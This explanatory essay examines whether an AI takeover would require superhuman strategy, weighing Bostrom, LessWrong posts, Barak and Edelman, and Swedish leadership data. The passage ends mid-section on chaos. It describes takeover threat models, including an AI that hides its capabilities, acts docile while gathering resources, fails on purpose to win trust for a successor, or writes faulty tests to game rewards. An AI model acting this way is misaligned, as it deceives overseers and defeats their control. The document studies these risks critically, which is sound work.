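# Would an AI takeover require superhuman strategy? Planning against governments and other adversaries

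## What strategic competence means and why takeover arguments invoke it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which an AI system, or a group of them, gains lasting control over human affairs against the will of humans. Writers on the long-term risks of AI differ mainly over how complete that control has to be. In a 2021 report quoted in *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set a high bar, requiring that AI systems seek power until together they permanently disempower roughly all of humanity. His definition doesn't require violence or that any single system take control alone.

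Most accounts of an AI takeover include an assumption about the system's strategic ability. The system begins as software with no army, no legal standing and little money, and people who notice what it is doing will try to stop it. To gain control, it has to carry out plans that succeed despite opposition from governments, companies and other AI systems, perhaps for months or years. People who take AI risk seriously disagree about whether that would require better strategy than any human organisation can manage, and about whether such strategy is possible.

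### Decisive strategic advantage

The standard term for the position a would-be conqueror needs comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit "complete world domination". An actor can hold this advantage without using it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to build one. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted.

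Bostrom argues that several things hold back human organisations in such a position, including risk aversion, fear of being overthrown by insiders, the losses conquest would bring, and confusion about what would follow. He expects these to restrain an AI less, partly because of its strategic ability. He thinks a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human level, might understand the situation better and so be less unsure how its bid for power would turn out.

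Bostrom writes that how far an agent can shape the future depends on its capabilities compared with those of other agents whose goals conflict with its own. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. It also says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on races between states to build superintelligence, argues that if AI improves military power only gradually, other states can run their own projects and keep rough parity. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), there may be no single step in AI capability that gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone one step behind. Showing that an AI system could take over therefore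 requires evidence about its rivals' capabilities as well as its own skill.

Recent policy writing often applies the term to countries. The passages collected in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), from writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks, mostly concern a nation that turns a lead in AI into lasting superiority over other nations. In a takeover, however, the AI itself must end up with the advantage. Either the nation or the AI could hold the advantage without the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a state that plans to dominate the world with their help may be relying on something it does not control.

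There are few clear historical examples of such an advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, in which one participant proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and later Pizarro each brought down a large empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that epidemics were a major cause of the empires' defeat and that many local rebels joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would also have human allies, and that its takeover might look from outside like a war between human factions. His reply seems right, but it makes the example depend less on weapons and more on alliance-building, which is a strategic skill. We can't tell from these conquests how much that skill contributed, because both coincided with epidemics.

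### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom listed six tasks to assess what a very capable machine could achieve in the world, because he did not think chess ratings or IQ scores would reveal this. He said that a system has a "cognitive superpower" if it excels sufficiently at one of the tasks. What counts as sufficient differs by task, as the last column shows.

| Superpower | Skills involved | What the system gains | Compared with |
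|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Greater intelligence | The rest of civilisation combined |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals reached, intelligent opposition overcome | Strategic rivals |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, persuasion | Human helpers, influence over states and organisations | The people it tries to influence |
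| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure | Computer security experts |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance | The rest of civilisation combined |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Wealth to spend on influence and resources | The rest of civilisation combined |

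*Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for the same reading group, applies the harshest comparison to all six, measuring one system against everybody else together. For strategizing, that would be an odd test and a much harder one than the book's. The comparison makes sense for economic output, which adds up across people, but a hundred mediocre planners do not together have the skill of one great planner, though a hundred allies do bring more resources.

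Bostrom uses strategizing to explain how an AI could turn its abilities into outcomes. In the takeover sequence he sketches, the AI first becomes superintelligent and then, during a period of secret preparation, uses its strategizing superpower to develop a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals. He also suggests that a system good at strategy and little else could use that skill to acquire the other five superpowers, for instance by becoming the project that human researchers choose to improve.

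The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence would necessarily bring a large gain in power. Bostrom reasons that since a small increase in brain size preceded humanity's rise, a much larger increase might bring far more power. Davis answers that far larger increases came earlier in evolution and brought no such power. A supercomputer might be to us as a person is to a mouse, but it might also be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

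A further weakness in Bostrom's account of the preparation phase is his stipulation that the AI will not adopt a plan so poor that people today can foresee its failure. This is a reasonable warning against complacency but weak evidence, because it assumes the competence that a sceptic would want him to demonstrate. He assumes much less elsewhere in the chapter, where he borrows a scenario from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He remarks that a human thought it up and that the strategizing behind it is therefore "merely human level". The superhuman contribution in that scenario is technology research. Bostrom's book therefore gives superhuman strategy a prominent place without making a takeover depend on it.

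### Modelling, planning and adapting

Strategic competence here means the ability to reach distant goals against opposition by modelling other actors, planning under uncertainty and adapting to their countermoves. Other sources group these skills differently. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that AI developers should test for. Two of them, "political strategy" (the social modelling and planning needed to gain influence among many actors) and "long-horizon planning", correspond to strategic competence. The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* also counts persuasion and coalition-building as strategic capacities, whereas Bostrom lists social manipulation separately. The more skills a definition includes, the easier it is to claim that strategy decides who wins.

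To see what each part involves, suppose a low-cost airline is thinking of opening a route that an established carrier already flies.

The newcomer has to start by modelling the incumbent. Say the newcomer expects to earn 10 million a year if the incumbent leaves its fares alone and to lose 5 million if the incumbent starts a fare war. If p is the probability of a fare war, the expected result is 10(1 − p) − 5p, which is positive as long as p is below two thirds. The hard part is estimating p. The newcomer needs to know how much cash the incumbent has, who there makes the decision, and whether that person's bonus depends on market share or on profit. The incumbent's public statements are poor evidence, since it has reason to threaten a fare war even if it would not fight one.

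The newcomer must also plan. It has to lease aircraft, hire crews and secure airport slots well before it knows how many passengers will come, and each step depends on the ones before it. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan works about 35 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 95 per cent lifts the total to about 60 per cent. A modest gain in foresight, meaning accuracy about what will follow from an action, therefore makes a long plan much more likely to work. The better planner still fails about 40 per cent of the time if it cannot change course.

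The remaining part of strategic competence is changing course. The incumbent might leave its fares alone and sign exclusive contracts with the region's large employers. The newcomer then has to notice this, work out what it means and find a reply, such as a different airport or a different class of customer, before its money runs out. Adapting well can make up for many bad predictions. The planning capability that Shevlane and colleagues describe explicitly includes adjusting to unexpected obstacles and adversaries, and doing so in novel settings without relying much on trial and error.

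A system can be strong in one of these parts and weak in another, which makes test results easy to misread. Shevlane and colleagues suggest high scores in forecasting competitions as one sign of political strategy. Such scores are good evidence about modelling but much weaker evidence about adaptation, because no one alters the events to defeat the forecaster.

### Five demands that a board game does not make

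People usually cite chess and Go as evidence that machines can out-plan humans. A struggle for a market, a ministry or a country is more open-ended than these games and places five additional demands on a strategist.

1. No fixed rules. A chess player knows every legal move. Political actors can break rules, invent new ones or fight over the rules themselves. The Baruch plan asked the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so the voting rule was part of what the two sides were contesting.

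2. Many actors with changing aims. A chess player has one opponent, who wants one thing throughout. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany as allies while the Americans hid their bomb project from the Soviets, and within a few years the two were rivals.

3. Unclear scoring. Checkmate settles who won. Bostrom observes that revolutions which succeed in overthrowing a government often fail to bring about what their leaders promised, and historians can argue for decades over whether a given policy worked. A system that learns from a score has nothing definite to learn from here.

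4. Slow feedback. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself and learn the result of each one almost at once. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, point out that nobody can assess the long-term strategy of a company or country with confidence until its leaders have carried it out.

5. No chance to restart. The loser at chess sets up the pieces again. A failed bid for power alerts its targets, who may then remove the means for a second attempt. Defenders are under the same constraint, since a successful takeover leaves them no second game.

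Human leaders also face all five of these demands and often handle them badly, so a "superhuman" strategist would have to outperform the best human groups, errors included, but wouldn't have to play perfectly. The demands affect different parts of strategic competence. Shifting aims mostly make other actors harder to model, while slow feedback and the inability to start over take away the trial and error by which people and machines usually learn to adapt.

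### Three questions that are easily confused

Someone who sees an AI model bungle a negotiation may conclude that AI takeover is a distant worry. That conclusion depends on three separate questions: whether current systems have superhuman strategic competence, whether such competence is possible, and whether a takeover requires it.

Whether superhuman strategy is possible depends on how much better than the best human groups any strategist could be. Research on business strategy has not settled this. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of predictions about new ventures, reviews the case on both sides and treats the matter as open. The sceptics it covers stress uncertainty too deep for probabilities and know-how that nobody has written down. There is also no agreed answer on whether a takeover would need superhuman strategy or whether something less would suffice. *AI Governance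 to Avoid Extinction* includes among its research questions what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage would take. Shevlane and colleagues note that a model can sometimes get a capability it lacks from its users, from hired people or from other AI systems. Whether present systems have the competence is the easiest of the three questions to test, but the answer goes out of date fastest.

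If a current AI system had superhuman strategic competence, that would prove such competence is possible. But if no current system has it, that doesn't show that it is impossible or that a takeover would require it.

Writers have taken three views on these questions. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that the danger point comes when agents are better than the best human groups at real-world strategic action. Barak and Edelman hold that the world is too unpredictable for superior intellect to give much strategic advantage, especially over people who have AI tools of their own. Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems with roughly human skills could disempower humanity if there were enough of them. If Karnofsky is right, the risk of takeover would remain even if Barak and Edelman are right about prediction.

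## The view that superior strategy is what decides

People who think strategy would decide a takeover argue that the AI would start from a weak position. It might earn money, recruit helpers or break into computers, but any of these could alert people who are able to switch it off. Even brilliant hacking wouldn't help an AI that set off an alarm in its first week. On this view, an AI's other abilities are useful only if it judges well when to use them.

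### Where strategizing enters Bostrom's sequence

Bostrom divides his takeover sequence into four phases, and strategizing matters much more in some than in others.

In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first, human programmers do most of the work. Strategizing plays no part yet, because progress depends on skill at AI programming.

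The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement makes it better at producing the next, and Bostrom expects its capability to rise sharply. Intelligence amplification, one of his six superpowers, drives this phase, and the system uses it to gain the other five. Strategizing is one of those five, so it results from this phase and need not be a cause of it.

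Strategizing matters most during covert preparation, when the AI draws up its long-term plan, conceals how capable it has become and acts docile while it gathers resources. Hacking and persuasion may carry out particular steps, but the plan determines which steps are worth the risk. Bostrom calls the danger here the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is strong. He warns that such an AI might not put its own survival first. If it expected its makers to build a successor with similar goals, Bostrom suggests, it might accept being shut down, or even fail in a way that led engineers to trust the successor more. He thinks it would be "hubristic" to suppose that people could anticipate every such consideration in an AI with a strategizing superpower.

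This is a good reason not to treat cooperative behaviour in a test as proof of safety, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could carry out such a plan. If good behaviour and reassuring failures are both consistent with a hidden plan, hardly any behaviour could be evidence against one.

A takeover scenario requires less superhuman strategy the more it relies on overwhelming technology. In Bostrom's account, overt implementation starts when the AI is strong enough to do without secrecy. In his main version, the AI then takes over using advanced technology, and strategy contributes little beyond the choice of moment. He also mentions a slower route in which the AI gains power through politics, financial markets, control of information or weapons that humans have already built. This route requires no new weapons technology, but the AI would be working through institutions whose members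 could resist at every stage, so its success would depend far more on strategy.

### Using one superpower to acquire the rest

Bostrom's claim that a system with one superpower can gain the others depends on a distinction between direct and indirect reach. An ability is within a system's indirect reach if the system lacks it now but could build whatever would provide it. A system good enough at intelligence amplification could write itself new mental modules, including ones for empathy and political judgement. A system skilled only at strategy would have to rely on human researchers to write them.

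Bostrom says it is unclear whether a system could have some superpowers but lack the rest for long. He can imagine a huge collective of human-like minds that is superhuman in economic output but lacks the strategizing superpower, or an engineering AI that excels only at inventing technology. He doubts the second example, because an engineer also has to interpret requests, obtain materials and deal with unexpected faults.

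The claim gives only limited support to the case for strategy, because if skill at AI research can produce skill at strategy, a lead in AI research may decide the outcome, with strategic skill as a by-product. A defender of strategy can answer that self-improvement might not teach a system enough about people. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* raises this possibility, noting that a very fast cycle of AI research would leave almost no time to interact with live humans during training, so the system would have to learn about them second-hand. The post's author does not find it plausible that this would keep strategic ability below the superhuman level, but does not rule it out.

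### A threshold defined by strategy

The same post contains the most explicit statement of the view. Its author, who writes as benwr on the discussion forum LessWrong, published it in 2025 to answer a question about timing: when should humanity count itself as having lost to AI agents? The answer is the arrival of "strategically superhuman" agents that people have neither given compatible goals nor effectively limited. The post defines such agents as "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". Among humans, it finds the relevant skills in world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, and it names at least three of them:

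- modelling and predicting the world in some broad domain, above all individual people and groups
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting the plan as conditions change

The post claims that existential risk from AI will not arrive before agents with human-level strategy do, and will probably arrive soon after. The earliest danger would therefore come at human-level strategy, below the threshold the post is named for. In its view, humans can build such agents without losing only if the agents' goals are compatible with human interests, or if people model the agents' capabilities with increasing accuracy and enforce limits on them. Otherwise, humans would be "more like pawns than players", though they might survive for a while.

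The post objects to simply watching for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across the board, because AGI and similar milestones, such as "transformative AI" and "superintelligence", deliberately leave open which capabilities matter. A system that beat the best human at everything would be a superb strategist, but it would also have many irrelevant skills, some of which might be harder to build than strategy. For example, an AI that is bad at solving a Rubik's Cube by hand can pay or persuade somebody to solve it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* reaches a similar conclusion about a leading chess program, which beats every human even though it does not understand every position better than every human.

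The Rubik's Cube example is the best argument in the post because it explains why strategy might deserve special treatment. A good strategist can hire an engineer, a lawyer or a programmer. An AI with a secret aim would find it harder to hire a strategist, since it would have to reveal the aim or accept advice about a different problem. But it could ask for advice on separate parts of the problem, or consult another AI system.

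The post's claim that danger will come "no sooner" than human-level strategy has less support. Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, argues that if an AI could engineer self-replicating machines, a chatbot's strategic skill might be enough to take over the world. Nobody has built such machines, but the example shows that the claim holds only if no other ability can grow strong enough to make up for poor planning.

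### Intelligence as the power to steer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach a similar conclusion without singling out strategy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they treat intelligence as a combination of prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, illustrates steering with Stockfish, a chess program that brings the game to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, short of turning it off. Both a brain and a chess program can qualify under this definition because it doesn't depend on their internal machinery.

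Under this definition, strategic competence is barely separate from intelligence. Modelling other actors is a form of prediction, and planning and adapting are forms of steering, so a system that became far more intelligent than people would also out-plan them.

The definition separates two things, and prediction is the easier one to measure because it can be scored objectively if the scoring rule is chosen well. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 80 per cent likely, and its reward equals the probability it gave to whatever happened. Reporting 80 per cent earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.8, so this rule rewards overconfidence. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability fixes the problem, because a forecaster that claims certainty and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score.

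People can't judge how well a system plans without knowing its goal. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled even though they want opposite results. In a chess test the goal is known, but outside such tests, a system that concealed its goal could look like a poor planner to people judging it by the goal they thought it had.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, criticizes defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. By that definition, he writes, Donald Trump may be the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin was the most intelligent person ever. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died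 poor, but a Britain full of people like him built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doubts that a single AI will out-think the world.

One respondent on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that people pursuing complex goals together need intelligent planning as well as social control. That seems right, as does a comment under Patel's post that extreme power can depend heavily on intelligence even if it also depends on charisma and appetite for risk. Stalin's career is a poor test of the definition because he had a state at his disposal. A fairer test would compare how far different agents get from the same starting position. Patel is still right on a narrower point, that training a system to excel at coding does not by itself make anyone trust it.

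### Whether strategizing is a distinct capability

If superior strategy decides whether an AI takeover succeeds, people need to know whether an AI has it before the AI uses it against them. How they should check depends on what kind of ability strategy is.

One answer is that strategizing is general intelligence applied to conflict. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales even though evolution never selected them for either. In their view, what matters is how much a mind can learn. A driver who has studied the map copes with a closed road better than one who has memorised a few routes, and might design a better street plan. They add that methods first developed for the board game Go later broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games. By the same reasoning, a system that became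 superb at science would also become good at politics, even if no one trained it for that.

Broad tests of learning and problem-solving may not give warning of superior strategic skill, so a special test of strategy may be needed. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that benchmarks meant to capture intelligence fail to predict how well language models answer questions, summarise or write code. A benchmark that cannot predict coding is unlikely to predict how well an AI would plan against a government. Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and notes that we would have no idea what it could do. It might be good at test questions and little else. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom himself shifts between several meanings of intelligence, and that skill at prediction and planning is quite different from what IQ tests mostly measure.

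The theory also has a gap, since Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a mature formal account of generality. The article *General intelligence* allows that a mind could be highly general and still lack the special support that humans evolved for outwitting other minds. Such a system might learn physics easily but be slow to understand people.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* instead treats strategic ability as a bundle of situated skills, whose value depends on where the agent is and what it can do there. If that is right, testers would have to examine each skill in the setting where the agent would use it, along with the agent's access and the controls around it. A high score in one setting would be weak evidence of how well the agent would do in another.

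Ozzie Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, writes that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and probably rose because of many other skills. If he is right, an AI might surpass them at strategic analysis fairly easily and still be unable to do their jobs. Gooen also suggests that making an organisation's overall strategy 20 per cent better might raise its profits by only half a per cent. He offers this figure as an illustration, without data, but if it is roughly right, better strategy alone would seldom decide who wins.

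A third possibility is that strategizing is a separate skill that could develop more slowly or more quickly than science and coding. Knight Lee expects it to develop more slowly. Developers can train a system to do whatever they can evaluate, and they can check an engineering design fairly quickly, but a long-term strategy takes years to show results. Evolution, by contrast, had hundreds of thousands of years to refine human judgement.

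The researcher Seth Herd replied that people learn wisdom mainly from stories of other people's successes and failures, which an AI can also read, rather than from their own long experiments. Lee accepted this but thought the benefit would level off, because people pass on surprising stories and ones that flatter their beliefs. Lee also conceded that an AI with ordinary strategic intuition might make superhuman decisions just by thinking for much longer and with less ego.

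Gooen doubts that slow feedback is such an obstacle. AI systems have improved at parts of programming that are hard to verify, such as writing code that is easy to maintain. He proposes testing strategic ability through forecasts, strategy-heavy video games, and predictions of what experts would conclude after deliberating. He also suggests having a trusted AI grade today's advice ten years from now. All of these tests are proxies, and the last would come too late to serve as a warning.

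If strategy is a separate talent, developers should track it separately, because results in mathematics or coding are weak evidence of whether a model is good or bad at it. General intelligence may well bring strategic skill eventually, but the delay could be short or long. Lee's most persuasive point is that we have no strong reason to expect AI to overtake humans at engineering and strategy at the same time. Separate measurement is therefore worthwhile even for people who think the talents will converge.

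### Resources and the moving threshold

Readers of *Not all capabilities will be created equal* objected that its threshold would keep changing, because it compares an AI with the best groups of humans, and those groups will have AI tools of their own. One commenter pointed out that the threshold would rise as the tools improved, so AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever crossing it. The author replied that the threshold has always moved, for example when crowdfunding let people coordinate in new ways.

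The commenter then suggested solving this by keeping human capacity permanently ahead of AI. The author agreed that this is possible in principle but had little hope for it, because AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements. The exceptions would be changes to humans themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces or children engineered for higher intelligence.

Gooen raised a related problem in the comments. If someone built a small strategic agent on a laptop, with bad goals, no enforced limits and very little money, humanity would surely not have lost that day. The author replied that the definition concerns strategic action, so it counts resources as well as reasoning. An AI sealed inside a perfect simulation would have no strategic power, and the laptop agent would qualify only if it had the means to rival the most capable human groups. Gooen remained unconvinced, though he granted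 that a system with better-than-human strategy and 10 billion dollars could do a fair amount of damage.

The reply keeps the definition workable but weakens the argument that strategy decides the outcome. If resources count toward the threshold, a mediocre planner with enormous wealth could cross it, and its victory would not show that planning was decisive. Showing that would require comparing agents with the same resources and different levels of skill.

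If an agent's resources count toward its strategic ability, it could become strategically superhuman without further training, as soon as somebody gave it control of a large company's accounts and staff. Developers who tested only the model would miss that change.

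## The view that the world is too unpredictable for superhuman strategy

A definition of "strategically superhuman" agents assumes that an agent could plan much better than the best human groups. Barak and Edelman doubt this. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and for the sake of argument they accept that somebody will build a system far better than all humans across many fields. They also accept that such a system might pursue goals over years, but they don't think its intelligence would give it much of an advantage in doing so, because the world is too unpredictable that far ahead.

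### Short-term and long-term AI

The argument starts by dividing work according to how people can judge it. People can assess a piece of software, a bridge design or a scientific paper on its own merits once it is finished. A bridge must stand for decades, but engineers can test the design for stability before construction. A strategy for raising a company's market value over ten years has no such test. Barak and Edelman call a system short-term if people can check its goals soon, and long-term if its goals involve planning over long periods and among many actors. A short-term system may still act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

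They argue that humans lose control only if some powerful AI has long-term goals and, in several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. If the second condition is false, people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems with short-term goals and use those systems against a hostile AI with long-term goals. Most of the essay argues against the second condition.

The division between research and leadership is not clear-cut. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture well before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof, while many politicians think mainly about the next election. If research can also require planning far ahead, a system that excels at research has already shown some of the skill that the essay attributes only to leaders.

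### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

The essay illustrates what superhuman strategy would have to look like by imagining two ways of using AI to run a company. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and suggests some, but people make the choice. The adviser can justify each suggestion by a measurable gain, such as the market share won by selling a product at a loss. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks with it to the end. This is like a chess program sacrificing its queen, where the only full justification may be an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies. The company's owners would therefore have to trust the AI blindly.

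Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies like the chief executive's work outside games, because surprises soon make a plan with many branches useless. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust such a system. This second objection matters for ordinary business but much less for takeover, since an AI with a secret plan would not submit it for approval.

The essay also considers a system with superhuman gut feeling, which makes judgements that nobody can explain but that turn out well over the long term. The essay can't rule this out, but it finds no support for it in the successes of deep learning. This may be the more realistic version of superhuman strategy. Good human leaders don't plan by working through every possible sequence of moves, and a machine with somewhat better judgement about people and priorities could out-plan them without doing so either.

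### Diminishing returns at longer horizons

The central claim is that skill matters less the further ahead one forecasts. Over a short range, a sophisticated forecaster beats a crude one by a wide margin. As the range grows, both make larger errors, until the sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Weather forecasts follow this pattern, and Barak and Edelman think economic forecasts do too. Borrowing a phrase from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, they say effort helps in a "Goldilocks zone" between questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage there.

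This seems true of many systems, but time is a poor measure of how hard something is to predict. Astronomers can estimate how many billions of years the sun will last, but nobody can predict where a bouncing pinball will be in a few seconds. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly argues that the horizon should take into account how chaotic or complex a system is. It adds that good rules of thumb can be hard to find and apply. Extra intelligence may bring diminishing gains at long range, but that doesn't mean people have already achieved all of them.

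The essay is also sceptical about persuasion. It argues that anyone who has tried to take a bone from a dog knows that superior intelligence has diminishing returns. But people get the bone more reliably than other dogs do, often by offering something better.

### What the Swedish test scores show

For evidence about humans, Barak and Edelman use the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to conscripts. They took the figures from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which matched men's test results at about age 18 with their later careers. The scale runs from 1 to 9, with 5 in the middle. The last column shows which jobs Barak and Edelman treat as needing longer-range decisions.

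| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 | Shorter |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 | Shorter |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 | Shorter |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 | Shorter |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 | Longer |
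| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 | Longer |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 | Longer |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 | Longer |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 | Longer |

According to the essay, if fast information processing were the key to leadership, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1 per cent for this ability, about three standard deviations above average, but they evidently don't. Heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower.

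The test could not have identified people that exceptional, because the top score of 9 covers the highest 4 per cent of test-takers. This limit doesn't support the idea that leaders are intellectual prodigies, since a group of prodigies would average close to 9. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, a larger study of Swedish executives by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, found a similar pattern. Among heads of firms with more than 10 billion kronor in assets, fewer than one in five were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability, and the median was in the top 17 per cent.

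But the gap between doctors and the heads of large firms is only about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly five IQ points. Among heads of firms, average scores also rise from 5.8 to 6.7 as firms get larger. This counts against the essay's reading, because the head of a large firm presumably has to plan further ahead and deal with more people than the head of a small one. Dal Bó and colleagues found the same pattern in politics, where scores rose from unsuccessful candidates to elected councillors, then to mayors and members of parliament.

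The way organisations choose leaders can explain why doctors still score higher than leaders on cognitive tests. Adams and colleagues estimated that noncognitive ability, which army psychologists judged in an interview, had a weight of 58 per cent in becoming a chief executive, compared with 31 per cent for cognitive ability and 12 per cent for height. An employer who wants several qualities will usually have to accept less of each. The median head of a large firm was in the top 5 per cent on the three traits combined, but only in the top 17 per cent on the cognitive test. Medicine and academic work select more heavily for cognitive ability. In the comparison by Dal Bó and colleagues, academic economists and political scientists had high cognitive scores but some of the lowest leadership scores. AI Impacts notes that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma would produce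 the Swedish numbers even if intelligence were very useful to a leader.

The table also shows who got each job, but the argument depends on who did it well. Adams and colleagues have better evidence on this, though it is mixed. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay of large-firm heads, and even less of the differences in policy and performance among executives who moved between firms. That fits the idea that measurable ability matters little at the top. However, pay rose with the traits in a nearly straight line, which would have flattened if ability had diminishing returns. More than 100 times as many men in lower management had better trait combinations than the median large-firm head but never reached such a post, so luck, experience or unmeasured skills must matter a great deal.

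The Swedish data support only the modest claim that being good at tests at 18 is not enough to make somebody a leader. We can't infer from them how a system far outside the human range would perform, or one that combined high intelligence with whatever else leaders need. Barak and Edelman assume that an AI's main advantage would be the sort of quick processing that IQ tests approximate. If an AI were also better at judging people, the scores would have little bearing on how it would perform.

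### Weak training signals, and what has changed since 2022

The essay also argues that developers would have trouble training a long-term strategist. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward for good results. If the reward comes only after many steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5 per cent risk at each step, a system gets through 100 steps only about 0.6 per cent of the time. At 1,000 steps it would practically never succeed, so it would have nothing to learn from. Chess programs avoid some of this problem because the rules limit their choices and they can return to an earlier position to try something else.

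Barak and Edelman therefore expected powerful systems to learn from short-term objectives, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. They thought experience on the job would add little, because training involves so much more material. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens, or word fragments, a year. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training data equals 500,000 years of work. The essay gives the figure as 5 million years, but its own numbers work out to 500,000.

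Part of the essay is now out of date. When it appeared, reinforcement learning had rarely succeeded outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and the resulting agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These models learn from whether a long series of actions succeeded, as well as from predicting the next word.

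The arithmetic about dead ends still holds, but the risk at each step has fallen because a model trained on much of what people have written doesn't start by acting at random. If it makes an irrecoverable mistake on only 0.1 per cent of steps, it completes 1,000 steps about 37 per cent of the time, which gives it plenty of rewards to learn from.

The remaining obstacle is that feedback on long-term strategy is slow and unclear. The essay's argument about training is therefore still fairly strong for strategy over years, but it no longer gives much reason to think AI will be poor at projects lasting days or weeks.

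The change in training also weakens a related argument that AIs won't pursue long-term goals. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI programmer that is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests. If it also wrote the tests, it could write a faulty one that lowered its score today but made its later tasks easier. They argue that it wouldn't, because training rewarded it for each task separately and never for the total. Training over longer stretches, in which early actions affect later rewards, would reward that sort of sacrifice. Even a system trained on short tasks might develop longer-term goals that happened to produce good scores, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things.

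### Chaos and the game of pinball

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, make a more general argument from physics that chaos limits what even unlimited computing power could predict. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially over time. Simulations of the atmosphere are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical averages. More computing power alone can't fix this, because every measurement contains some error that grows over time.

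Heninger (2023) analyzes a simplified pinball table. Three round disks stand in a triangle, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. The table has no friction or slope, and the ball moves at a constant speed.

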